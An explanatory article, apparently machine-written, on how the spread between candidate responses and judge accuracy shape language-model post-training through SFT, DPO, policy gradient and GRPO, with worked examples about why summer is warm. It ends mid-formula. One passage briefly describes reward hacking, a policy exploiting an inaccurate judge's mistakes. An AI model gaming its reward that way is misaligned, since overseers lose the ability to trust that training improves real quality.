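# Weaker generators and stronger judges: how variation between responses drives AI training

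## How models learn from compared responses

A large language model first learns to predict text. At that stage it is about as likely to continue a question as to answer it, so developers put it through post-training, a series of shorter training stages that make it useful to users. Many post-training methods compare responses. Developers collect several responses to one prompt, a person or a program decides which are better, and developers update the model's parameters to make the better ones more likely. People used to make most of these decisions, but other language models now make many of them, partly because human labels are slow and expensive to collect.

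When all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, even a perfect decision about which is best teaches the model very little. One way to get more variation is to have a weaker model write some or all of the responses and a stronger model judge them. This puts worse text into the training data than the developers could have had, which is counterproductive for some training methods, depending on what the update does with a bad response.

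### The loop and its formulas

The loop begins with a *prompt*, a question or request. A *generator* writes candidate responses, and a *judge* scores or ranks them. The judge can be a language model with written instructions, an automatic checker that compares an answer with a known solution, or a *reward model*, which is trained to give each response one number for its quality. The *update* then uses these scores or rankings to change the parameters of the *policy*, the language model being trained, which may also be the generator. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the reinforcement learning version, in which the loop repeats, often for thousands of batches, with new responses each time. Other versions run the generator and judge once, store the results and train on them.

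Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a response, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, produces $y$ in answer to $x$. The simplest update is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the policy more likely to produce the responses in the dataset. The formula doesn't include a second response or a score, so SFT on a weak model's writing pulls the policy toward that writing. A judge can still help by filtering. In rejection sampling, the generator writes many candidates (10 to 30 or more per prompt in successful implementations, according to Lambert), a reward model ranks them, and SFT uses only the top ones.

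The other methods use the bad responses too. Their usual raw material is the preference pair, two responses to one prompt with one marked chosen and the other rejected, and their usual theory of such pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r$ and that

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

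The chance that a judge picks one response over another depends only on the gap between their scores. It is one half when the scores are equal and approaches one as the first response's lead grows. To make a reward model give high probability to the judges' actual choices, developers train it by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over pairs with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$. Shifting every score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a weaker generator can be useful because two mediocre responses one point apart count as much as two excellent responses one point apart.

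Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on such pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a standard goal: earn a high reward, minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (normally the policy as it stood before this stage). The best possible policy for that goal has a known form, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log (\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry subtracts one reward from another, so the awkward prompt term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself. Call $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ the policy's implicit reward for a response, and write $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ for its values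 on the chosen and the rejected one. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\big].$$

Minimising it makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against where the reference model stood. The step that a single pair produces is easier to read than the loss:

$$\beta \cdot \sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w) \cdot \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

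The bracketed term points the update toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The factor in front of it is large when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the policy gets the order right. The judge affects the update only by deciding which response is $w$ and which is $l$, so the label is the same whether the judge slightly or strongly prefers the chosen response.

Policy gradient methods use the scores themselves. Their update follows

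$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad A(x,y) = r(x,y) - b(x),$$

which makes a response more likely if it scored above a baseline $b$ and less likely if it scored below, in proportion to the difference. That difference is called the advantage. A common baseline is the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. At zero advantage the response changes nothing.

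Policy gradient averages over responses sampled from the policy itself ($y \sim \pi_\theta$), or from a slightly older version with a correction for the difference. DPO can use pairs from any source, although in the outline that Rafailov and colleagues give, both responses are sampled from the reference model. When the model that produced the pairs was unavailable, they first fine-tuned a reference model on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch between it and the source of the pairs. Responses from a weaker generator are therefore easier to use in DPO than in policy gradient.

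### One prompt, four responses

Suppose the prompt asks why summer is warmer than winter. Response A explains that the Earth's axis tilts, so that in summer the days are longer and the sunlight falls more directly. B mentions the tilt without explaining its effect. C says only that the sun is stronger in summer. D makes the common mistake of claiming that the Earth is closer to the sun in summer. A reward model scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1, respectively.

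Rejection sampling keeps A and fine-tunes on it. For DPO, a developer might pair A with D. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a judge prefers A is $\sigma(3)$, about 95 percent. The DPO update makes the model more likely to talk about tilt and less likely to talk about distance. A policy gradient method can use the average of the four scores, 0.5, as the baseline. The advantages are then 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, so all four responses contribute to the update, which also favors B over C.

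Suppose the generator instead writes four versions of a decent explanation that differ by a word or two, with scores of 1.02, 1.00, 0.99 and 0.99. The average is 1.00, and the advantages are 0.02, 0, −0.01 and −0.01. The largest push is 75 times weaker than before. A judge choosing between the best and the worst would pick the best about 50.7 percent of the time. SFT on the top response still works to some extent, but if the policy wrote that response, it was already likely to write it again.

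DPO loses its signal differently. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so the factor in front of the bracket is exactly $\beta/2$ for every pair, however close the two responses are in quality. But the bracket shrinks when two responses are nearly identical, because their gradients nearly cancel. Only the few words that differ contribute to the update, and the label on those words is not much better than a coin toss. If four responses are equally good but worded very differently, the bracket stays large, and the policy takes a full-sized step in a direction that has little to do with quality. Across many prompts, these steps partly cancel if the labels are random, but they add up if the judge consistently favors, say, longer responses.

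Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy gradient method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the summer example, that turns the varied responses' advantages into roughly 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3, and the near-identical ones into roughly 1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8. Differences of a hundredth of a point now affect training at least as strongly as the difference between a right explanation and a wrong one. Lambert notes this bias toward prompts with little variation, and also a proposal to drop the division, though that gives less weight to hard problems that only one sample in the group solved. When the scores tie exactly, as when a checker marks all four answers correct, the division has no difference to magnify.

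Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, illustrate the same contrast with real prompts. "Are you an AI assistant?" draws minor variations on yes. "How to hack a computer?" can draw anything from a refusal to full compliance. Their measure of the difference, preference variance, is

$$\text{PVar}_\theta[x] = \operatorname{Var}_{y_i, y_j \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[P_\theta(y_i \succ y_j \mid x)\big],$$

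the spread of the preference probability over pairs of responses that the policy might write. In the definition the probability comes from the policy's own implicit rewards. In practice they estimate it with a fixed outside reward model. It cannot exceed 0.25. By that estimate the four varied responses about summer come to 0.109, and the near-identical ones to 0.000025. Theorems on this quantity, and on its cousin reward variance (the spread of a judge's scores for one model's responses to one prompt), put a ceiling on how large an update such a prompt can produce.

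### Three things called variance

The word "variance" has three meanings in this literature, and readers who confuse them will see a contradiction between papers that recommend more variance and papers that recommend less.

One of the three kinds of variance is the spread in real quality among the candidates. For example, the correct explanation of summer is better than the mistaken one. Only this kind of variance contains information about quality.

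A language model judge may give the same response different scores on different tries. This judge noise adds to reward variance, which is calculated from the measured scores. If each score is the response's true quality plus an independent error, reward variance is the sum of the variance in quality and the variance in error. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a point. The judge will then rank D above A about once in 90,000 tries, and C above B about 8 times in 100. It will misorder the best and worst of the near-identical responses 48 times in 100. The scores for a prompt can therefore vary substantially even when the responses hardly differ. Setting the judge's temperature to zero is a common way to make its scores more consistent, but the judge can still repeat the same mistake every time, and averaging its scores doesn't remove that mistake.

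The remaining meaning of "variance" is the statistical error of the gradient estimate. The policy gradient is an average over every response the policy could write, but training estimates it from a handful. A different four samples would have given a different update, even with a perfect judge. In reinforcement learning papers, "variance reduction" means reducing this error, mainly by subtracting a baseline from the scores. Without a baseline, scores of 102, 101, 100 and 99 would make all four responses much more likely and obscure the useful differences between them. Subtracting 100 changes the scores to 2, 1, 0 and −1 but leaves the average update over many samples the same. Using more samples also reduces the error. Neither method makes the responses differ in quality if they did not already.

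### Who writes and who judges

The policy can both generate responses and judge them. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early case, from Anthropic. A helpful model answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, criticised its own answers against one of 16 written principles, and revised them. SFT on the revisions followed. In a reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a separate "feedback model", typically one with only pretraining, answered a multiple-choice question about which was less harmful. The common summary of the method as a model judging its own outputs is therefore accurate only for the critiques. Bai and colleagues also found that training on the feedback model's probabilities worked much better than training on verdicts of 0 or 1, which they attributed to the probabilities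 being well calibrated. Using probabilities also keeps a record of which pairs were nearly tied.

A developer can instead keep the policy's own responses and use a stronger judge. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues) describes the typical form, in which the policy, after SFT, writes two responses and a strong model marks the better one. The responses stay close to what the policy would normally write, but they vary only as much as the policy's output does.

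Putting a weaker generator under a stronger judge loosens that limit. In the pipelines that Sharma and colleagues studied, GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations and the stronger GPT-4 gave the feedback. For their own DPO pairs they took one response from the model that wrote the demonstrations and one from the policy, because that produced better models than two responses from the policy. They also raised the obvious objection, that a model strong enough to judge could simply write the responses. In their experiments, plain SFT on GPT-4's text matched or beat the longer procedure. Judging is not always the cheaper job either, since the judge has to read every candidate. (Some developers skip the judge altogether and mark the stronger model's response as chosen.)

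The use of several generators with one judge goes back to *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a dataset built from 63,967 instructions. For each instruction, Cui and colleagues drew four models at random from a pool of 17 "to avoid the sameness of comparison responses". The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 then scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, so it sometimes scored its own responses. The pool included several sizes of the same model family so that one writing style would appear at different levels of quality and a reward model could not simply learn to recognise the style.

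They also tried to reduce judge noise by showing GPT-4 all four responses at once. Their evidence that this helped is suggestive. A reward model trained on overall scores, which GPT-4 had given one response at a time, was about three points less accurate on one of four human-labelled test sets and roughly level on the others. But GPT-4 had also not broken those scores down by aspect, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes. Later open recipes, including Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, adapted the idea of drawing responses from several models.

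In the reverse arrangement, a weak judge evaluates a strong generator. Developers may have to accept this once the policy is more capable than anything available to check it. Bai and colleagues hoped to avoid that position because they expected AI supervision of powerful systems to work only if the supervisor's ability kept pace with that of the supervised model. A weak judge can still be useful. Guo and colleagues used reward models of only 1 and 3 billion parameters to select prompts with high preference variance, and this selection still beat a simpler rule based on the gap between scores. An automatic checker with no general ability can mark the arithmetic of a far more capable model. The judge needs to be accurate about the differences between the responses it compares, and those differences get harder to detect as the responses become more similar.

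## Theory: why learning slows when responses score alike

When responses get similar scores, the policy gradient update is small. We can't tell from the formula alone how small the update has to be, whether it can grow later in training, or whether a more accurate judge would fix the problem. Several theorems address these questions, most of them by analyzing reward variance.

### Reward variance as a difference between two samples

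For a prompt $x$, write $V(x)$ for the average score of the policy's responses. Reward variance is the average squared distance from that mean:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(r(x,y) - V(x))^2\big].$$

An equivalent form uses pairs. Draw two responses $y$ and $y'$ independently from the policy and expand the squared difference between their scores $r$ and $r'$:

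$$\mathbb{E}[(r - r')^2] = \mathbb{E}[r^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[r]\,\mathbb{E}[r'] + \mathbb{E}[r'^2] = 2\big(\mathbb{E}[r^2] - V^2\big) = 2\operatorname{Var}[r].$$

Reward variance is therefore half the expected squared difference between the scores of two samples. Multiplying every score by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$, so comparing the variances from two judges only makes sense when their scores are on the same scale.

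If a policy wrote each of the four varied answers about summer equally often, its reward variance on that prompt would be 1.25. For the four near-identical answers, the variance would be 0.00015, about 8,300 times smaller.

### A ceiling on the gradient

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that a prompt with low reward variance can only produce a small gradient. With scores between −1 and 1,

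$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le 6LJ \cdot \operatorname{Var}[r]^{1/3}.$$

Here $L$ is the maximum length of a response in tokens (the word pieces that a language model writes one at a time), and $J$ measures how strongly the model's raw outputs can react to a change in its parameters. The average score $V(x)$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so the policy learns as little from a prompt on which every response is equally bad as from one on which every response is equally good.

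The proof separates responses that score within a threshold $c$ of the average from the outliers. A language model chooses each token through a softmax, a function that turns raw outputs into probabilities that sum to one, so one token can become more likely only if others become less likely. Among scores within $c$ of the average, swapping one token for another changes the expected score by at most $2c$, and this part of the gradient is at most $2LJc$. By Chebyshev's inequality, a response scores more than $c$ from the average with probability at most $\operatorname{Var}/c^2$, so the outliers contribute at most $4LJ\operatorname{Var}/c^2$. Adding the two parts and setting $c = \operatorname{Var}^{1/3}$ gives the bound above.

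The cube root comes from that choice of $c$, so it doesn't establish the rate at which real training slows. A shorter argument gives a tighter bound. With $V$ as the baseline, the gradient is the average of $(r - V)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. The length of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is at most $2LJ$, so the length of the gradient is at most $2LJ$ times the standard deviation of the scores. Since that standard deviation is at most 1 here, this bound is always below the published one. Both bounds go to zero as the variance does, but at different rates.

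The result also holds for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method that limits how far one round of updates can move the policy. Rescaling gradients with Adam, the standard optimizer, does not solve the problem, because Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch of prompts, and the low-variance prompts still contribute almost nothing compared with the others. SFT does not have this problem because its gradient comes from supplied responses, whether or not the policy would have written them.

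Razin and colleagues expected the problem mainly when training tries to reverse a habit of the model or when the task looks unlike the text from pretraining. In both cases, nearly everything the model is likely to write may be equally bad. They looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of text-generation tasks, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of its seven datasets had many prompts on which the scores were low and hardly varied, and reinforcement learning did little for those prompts. Reinforcement learning also did worse relative to SFT on datasets where such prompts were more common. That comparison alone is weak evidence because datasets differ in many other ways, but controlled experiments that ruled out insufficient exploration also showed extremely slow learning. Raising the learning rate, adjusting the temperature and adding a bonus for varied output did not solve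 the problem.

### From a small gradient to a long wait

A small gradient at the start does not by itself prove that training will be slow. The gradient could grow quickly once the policy begins to move. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed that it cannot. They considered the usual objective, expected reward minus a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for drifting from the initial policy, and asked how long training takes to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a fixed amount $\gamma$. Write $\bar v$ for the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. Their Theorem 1 is

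$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{\min\{1 - e^{-\gamma/9},\; 1 - e^{-7/(3\lambda)}\}}{8L^2J^2} \cdot \bar v^{\,-1/3},$$

where $J$ is now the largest value that the sensitivity reaches along the way. An eightfold fall in variance doubles the minimum time, and a thousandfold fall multiplies it by ten. If every training prompt drew responses like the near-identical answers about summer, the minimum would be about 20 times longer than with the varied ones.

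The reward that has to rise by $\gamma$ can be the true quality of the responses, on any prompt, even if training uses a different reward. This is because the proof limits how far the parameters can move in any direction.

The central step of the proof is a limit on how fast the variance itself can grow. Variance changes when the policy shifts probability from some responses to others. The gradient sets the speed of that shift, and the gradient is at most a multiple of $v^{1/3}$. Each response also counts in proportion to its squared distance from the mean score, and these squared distances average out to $v$. Multiplying the two gives

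$$\frac{dv}{dt} \le 24L^2J^2\, v^{4/3}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v(t) \le \frac{v(0)}{\big(1 - 8L^2J^2\, v(0)^{1/3}\, t\big)^3}.$$

The denominator reaches zero at $t = 1/(8L^2J^2v(0)^{1/3})$, and halfway to that time the variance can have grown at most eightfold. This is the sense in which the higher derivatives vanish along with the gradient: the landscape is flat, and its slope also changes slowly as the policy moves. Adding up the gradient over time gives the greatest distance the parameters can have travelled, which in turn limits the change in any expected reward. (The full proof tracks the variance of the score with the drift penalty included. The penalty is zero at the start and only slows the growth.)

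The bound is useless for forecasting how long training will take. With responses of up to 1,000 tokens, a desired gain of 0.1, a variance of 0.001, a weak penalty, $J = 1$ and a learning rate of one in a million, the guaranteed wait is only about a hundredth of one plain gradient step. A larger $J$ shortens it further. The theorem is useful for establishing the direction of the effect, and accuracy appears nowhere in it. $J$ could also grow during training and make up for low variance, but the close link between variance and early progress in the paper's experiments suggests that this does not happen much in practice.

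A lower bound on learning time also does not imply that more variance helps. High variance removes one obstacle to fast learning, but a judge that scores responses by length can produce high variance too, and the policy will then learn to write longer responses, whether or not they are better.

### Accurate judges that teach slowly

A judge's accuracy is the share of response pairs that it puts in the right order. Accuracy depends only on the ranking, while reward variance depends on the distances between scores, so a judge can have high accuracy with low variance, or the reverse. Razin and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that for any initial policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which true quality rises arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one under which it rises quickly.

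To illustrate the construction, suppose one judge scores the four varied answers about summer, A to D, at 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01. The rest of its range goes to responses that the policy almost never writes, with a physicist's full derivation at 1 and gibberish at −1. This judge orders every pair correctly, but the policy gets almost no signal from it. Another judge gives 1 to A, the correct explanation, and then reverses the rest, with −0.98 for D, −0.99 for C and −1 for B. It orders only three of the six pairs correctly, yet training on its scores quickly makes A more likely. With $n$ possible responses, a judge of this kind orders a share $2/n$ of the pairs correctly, which is practically zero when $n$ counts every possible text. The training time needed is at most proportional to $1/\pi_0(A)$, where $\pi_0(A)$ is the probability that the initial policy writes A, so the policy must already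 be able to produce the good response now and then.

With exact gradients, multiplying the cautious judge's scores by 50 would speed up training, much as a higher learning rate would. In practice, gradients are estimated from samples. When the true gradient is tiny, sampling error may dominate the estimate, and the multiplication enlarges that error too. Razin and colleagues tried rescaling in preliminary experiments and found that the trends stayed the same.

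Accuracy still matters, because the theorem describes only early training, when a rough judge with well-separated scores can do better than a more accurate one. As training continues, the policy is more likely to exploit an inaccurate judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. Accuracy also matters more in best-of-N sampling, where a model writes $N$ responses at the time of use and a judge keeps the top one. Only the order of the scores counts there, and Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal.

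Theorem 3 shows that no single judge is best for every policy. Suppose a prompt has two excellent responses, A and B. One judge gives a high score to A and the same low score to everything else, and a second judge does the same for B. A policy that already writes A fairly often learns quickly from the first judge. If it writes B only once in a million tries, it learns slowly from the second judge, which gives practically all its samples the same low score. The minimum training time grows with the inverse square root of the rewarded response's probability, so making that response 100 times rarer makes the minimum ten times longer. A policy that often writes B and rarely writes A learns faster from the second judge, even if both policies start with the same average quality. A leaderboard that ranks reward models without considering the policy therefore leaves out something that matters for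 training.

Theorem 1 holds for ordinary language models that write one token after another. Theorems 2 and 3 hold for *tabular* policies, in which every complete response has its own adjustable number, so nothing learned about one response carries over to a similar one. All three theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Real training doesn't use tabular policies, exact gradients or infinitely small steps, so evidence that the conclusions still hold there has to come from experiments.

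### Preference variance and DPO

DPO trains on pairs of responses rather than scores. Guo and colleagues adapted the 2023 argument to DPO using preference variance, which is the variance of the probability $P$ that one sampled response beats another. Swapping the two responses turns $P$ into $1 - P$, so $P$ averages one half over all pairs, and preference variance is the average of $(P - \tfrac12)^2$.

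If two responses' scores differ by 0.2, the Bradley-Terry probability that the better one wins is $\sigma(0.2) = 0.55$, and the pair contributes $(0.55 - 0.5)^2 = 0.0025$ to preference variance. With a score gap of 2, the probability is $\sigma(2) = 0.88$ and the contribution is about 0.145, or 58 times as much. Squaring the gaps would give a ratio of 100, but the ratio here is smaller because $\sigma$ flattens as it nears one. For small gaps, preference variance is close to an eighth of reward variance. One very bad response can greatly raise reward variance, but it cannot push preference variance past 0.25.

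Guo and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 bounds the DPO gradient on a prompt:

$$\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x)\| \le 8\beta LJ \cdot \text{PVar}_\theta[x]^{1/3}.$$

The proof splits the pairs into near-even ones, with $P$ within $c$ of one half, and lopsided ones. The near-even pairs contribute at most $4\beta LJc$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the lopsided pairs are at most a fraction $\text{PVar}/c^2$ of all pairs, so they contribute at most $4\beta LJ\,\text{PVar}/c^2$. Choosing $c$ to minimize the sum of these bounds gives the cube root, as before, with a constant of about 7.6, which is rounded up to 8 in the theorem.

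DPO learns from its first batch, but this theorem implies that the gradient is zero at that point. Its preference probabilities come from the policy's own implicit rewards. When training starts, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero, every $P$ is one half, and preference variance is zero. The conflict arises because the proof draws the chosen and rejected responses independently from the policy, with no judge to decide which is which. This amounts to training on labels assigned at random, whose gradients cancel out on average at the start.

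Putting the judge back gives a more useful result. Suppose the judge picks $y_i$ over $y_j$ with probability $P^*$. For pairs drawn from the policy, the average DPO step is then

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P^* - P_\theta)\,(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x))\big].$$

At the start $P_\theta$ is one half, and the step is at most $4\beta LJ$ times the square root of the preference variance computed from the judge's probabilities. Guo and colleagues' intuition holds in this form. For the pair with a gap of 0.2, labels split 55 to 45 percent, so most of the push cancels and the remainder is proportional to 0.05, against 0.38 for the pair with a gap of 2. But this holds only if labels are drawn at random with the judge's probabilities. If the judge always marks the higher-scoring response as chosen, $P^*$ is 0 or 1 and both pairs push with the full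 weight of 0.5, however small the gap. Guo and colleagues labelled pairs this way in their main experiments, taking the highest- and lowest-scored responses.

They also proved a version that replaces the policy's preference variance with an outside reward model's estimate, plus error terms. One error term is twice the largest disagreement between the outside scores and the policy's implicit rewards. With the summer scores, this term would be at least 4 at the start of training, while preference variance never exceeds 0.25, so the bound is too loose to be useful at that point. Guo and colleagues got better results from prompts with high preference variance, which supports the measure more strongly than either theorem does.

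### Groups marked right or wrong

The effect is easiest to calculate when an automatic checker gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. If the policy answers a given problem correctly with probability $p$, two sampled answers get different scores with probability $2p(1-p)$. The reward variance is half of that, $p(1-p)$. This variance is highest, at 0.25, when the policy succeeds half the time, and it is zero when the policy always succeeds or always fails.

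Now sample a group of $k$ answers. All of them are correct with probability $p^k$ and all wrong with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that the whole group scores the same is

$$p^k + (1-p)^k.$$

| Success rate $p$ | Reward variance | All same, $k=4$ | All same, $k=8$ | All same, $k=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.80 or 0.20 | 0.16 | 41% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.0475 | 81% | 66% | 44% |
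| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.0099 | 96% | 92% | 85% |

More than half of all groups of eight responses tie once the success rate rises above about 92 percent or falls below about 8 percent. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives the same formula and puts the share of tied groups at 85 percent at the worst point of training.

Under GRPO, a tied group contributes nothing because every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that this holds even with the clipping GRPO uses to limit each step, and that only the drift penalty, if used, still acts on the policy. A tie can occur even when the checker marks every answer accurately, so a perfectly accurate judge can still provide no training signal. *ExTra* calls this degeneracy, *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) refers to zero-variance prompts, and *Advantage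 Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls it advantage collapse and warns that loss and accuracy curves can look stable while it happens.

In GRPO, groups with mixed scores behave differently than the variance formula suggests, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a group of eight with four right answers, each right answer gets an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer gets −1. With seven right answers, each right answer gets 0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. The squared advantages add up to eight in both cases. So with right-or-wrong scores, low variance affects GRPO mainly by making mixed groups rare, and it hardly shrinks the updates from those groups. The time bound of the 2025 paper assumes scores that are not divided by the standard deviation, so it does not transfer directly to GRPO.

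Ties are common in practice. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a GRPO run on MATH, a set of competition problems, with groups of eight responses. In 58.8 percent of the 16,882 training steps, all the responses in a group scored the same, and the share rose from 53.6 percent early in training to 61.8 percent late. If success rates had been spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about 22 percent of groups would have tied, so most problems in that run must have been far too easy or far too hard for the policy.

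*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that, across checkpoints, the model's relative performance had a correlation of −0.86 with the share of problems for which no answer in the group was correct. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that fails more problems outright will usually score worse whatever the cause.

The zero also depends on the choice of baseline. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the group mean with a fixed reference point, so that every correct answer gets +1 and every wrong one −1. Training on a group of eight failures then makes all eight responses less likely, which on average raises the chance of a success next time. But the size of the average update is proportional to the slope of $p$ with respect to the parameters. For right-or-wrong scores, $p$ is the expected reward, so the 2023 ceiling applies to its slope. That slope must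 be small when the policy almost never succeeds, even though tied groups now contribute to the update.

### Variety from another generator

The variance in all these results is variance under the policy, which depends on the responses the policy is likely to write and how the judge scores them. A second generator can add both good and bad responses to the training data without changing this variance.

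The effect of training on another model's responses depends on the update method. Policy gradient can use these responses if it reweights each one by the ratio of the two models' probabilities of writing it. The average update then equals the policy's own gradient, so the same upper bound applies. Without the reweighting, the update follows a different objective, which the theorems don't cover. DPO doesn't need this correction, and a pair of responses from another model can produce a large update even on a prompt where the policy's own responses all score the same.

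Some evidence suggests that outside responses can help by changing the policy before reinforcement learning. In the 2023 experiments, Razin and colleagues found that a round of SFT on supplied responses greatly reduced the number of prompts with low reward variance. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after SFT on 1 percent of the prompts reached 96 percent of the reward that it reached after SFT on all of them. However, the supplied responses were good ones of a kind that the policy rarely wrote, while a weaker generator mostly adds bad responses.

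Suppose a policy gets a problem right eight times out of eight, and a developer breaks the tie by adding one wrong answer from a weaker model to the group. Under GRPO's formula, without reweighting, the right answers get advantages of 0.35 each and the wrong one gets −2.83. By far the largest push is to make the policy less likely to write something it hardly ever wrote. A tabular policy would gain almost nothing from this. A neural network might also become less prone to related mistakes on harder problems, but these theorems don't cover how networks generalise.

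## Theory: when a quality gap gives a reliable signal

A wide spread of scores helps only if better responses usually score higher, which is more likely when the responses differ a lot in quality.

### A wider gap in place of a better judge

Suppose two responses differ in true quality by $D$, and the judge's score for each is its true quality plus an independent error from a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. The difference between the two scores then has mean $D$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$, so the judge ranks the pair correctly with probability

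$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{s\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. With $D = 0.5$ and $s = 0.5$, this is 76 percent. Doubling $D$ raises it to 92 percent, and so does halving $s$, because only the ratio of the two matters. To halve $s$ by averaging, a developer would need four independent scores for each response. Using a weaker generator for one of the responses might double the gap at no extra judging cost. The benefit runs out quickly, though. Doubling the gap again, to $D = 2$, gives 99.8 percent, and a still weaker generator can hardly improve on that.

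Real judges can do better or worse than this illustration suggests. If a judge is too harsh toward every answer to a hard prompt, the error lowers both scores equally and cancels, but a systematic preference doesn't cancel. Suppose the worse response is longer and the judge adds 0.6 points for its length. With the original $D$ and $s$, the score difference now averages −0.1, and the judge picks the better response only 44 percent of the time. Halving $s$ lowers this to 39 percent, because the judge gets the pair right only through random error. If one generator habitually writes longer responses, this bias will favor it on pair after pair.

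### What wrong labels do to preference training

Suppose each label flips at random with probability $\varepsilon$. A response that should win with probability $p$ then wins with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses the left-hand side to build a corrected loss, which also works for DPO. The right-hand side shows that, without the correction, every preference moves toward one half, but none crosses it as long as fewer than half the labels flip. The order of the responses therefore stays the same, but the gaps between them shrink. With 10 percent of labels flipped, plain DPO would train toward a gap of 1.8 between the best and worst answers about summer instead of 3, and a true gap of 1 would shrink to 0.78.

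Flipped verdicts that favor one side can change which response ranks higher. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives the general formula, in which the winning probability becomes $(1-\varepsilon_0)\,p + \varepsilon_1(1-p)$. Suppose a judge favors whichever response it reads first, so that it overturns 10 percent of the verdicts that should go to the first response ($\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$) and 30 percent of those that should go to the second ($\varepsilon_1 = 0.3$). Two equally good responses then come out 60 to 40 in favor of the first. Developers can correct this bias by shuffling the order in which the judge reads the responses, but shuffling doesn't correct a bias toward one generator's style.

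Random flips also increase the amount of data that training needs. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, proved this for DPO and several related losses in a simplified setting. Each prompt is a point on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and the points cluster around two directions. The right response is a single token, and it is the opposite token for the other cluster. A number $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are. After a limited number of training steps on $N$ pairs, the share of new pairs that the policy ranks wrongly is, with high probability, at most

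$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right), \qquad\text{provided}\qquad \varepsilon \le \tfrac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

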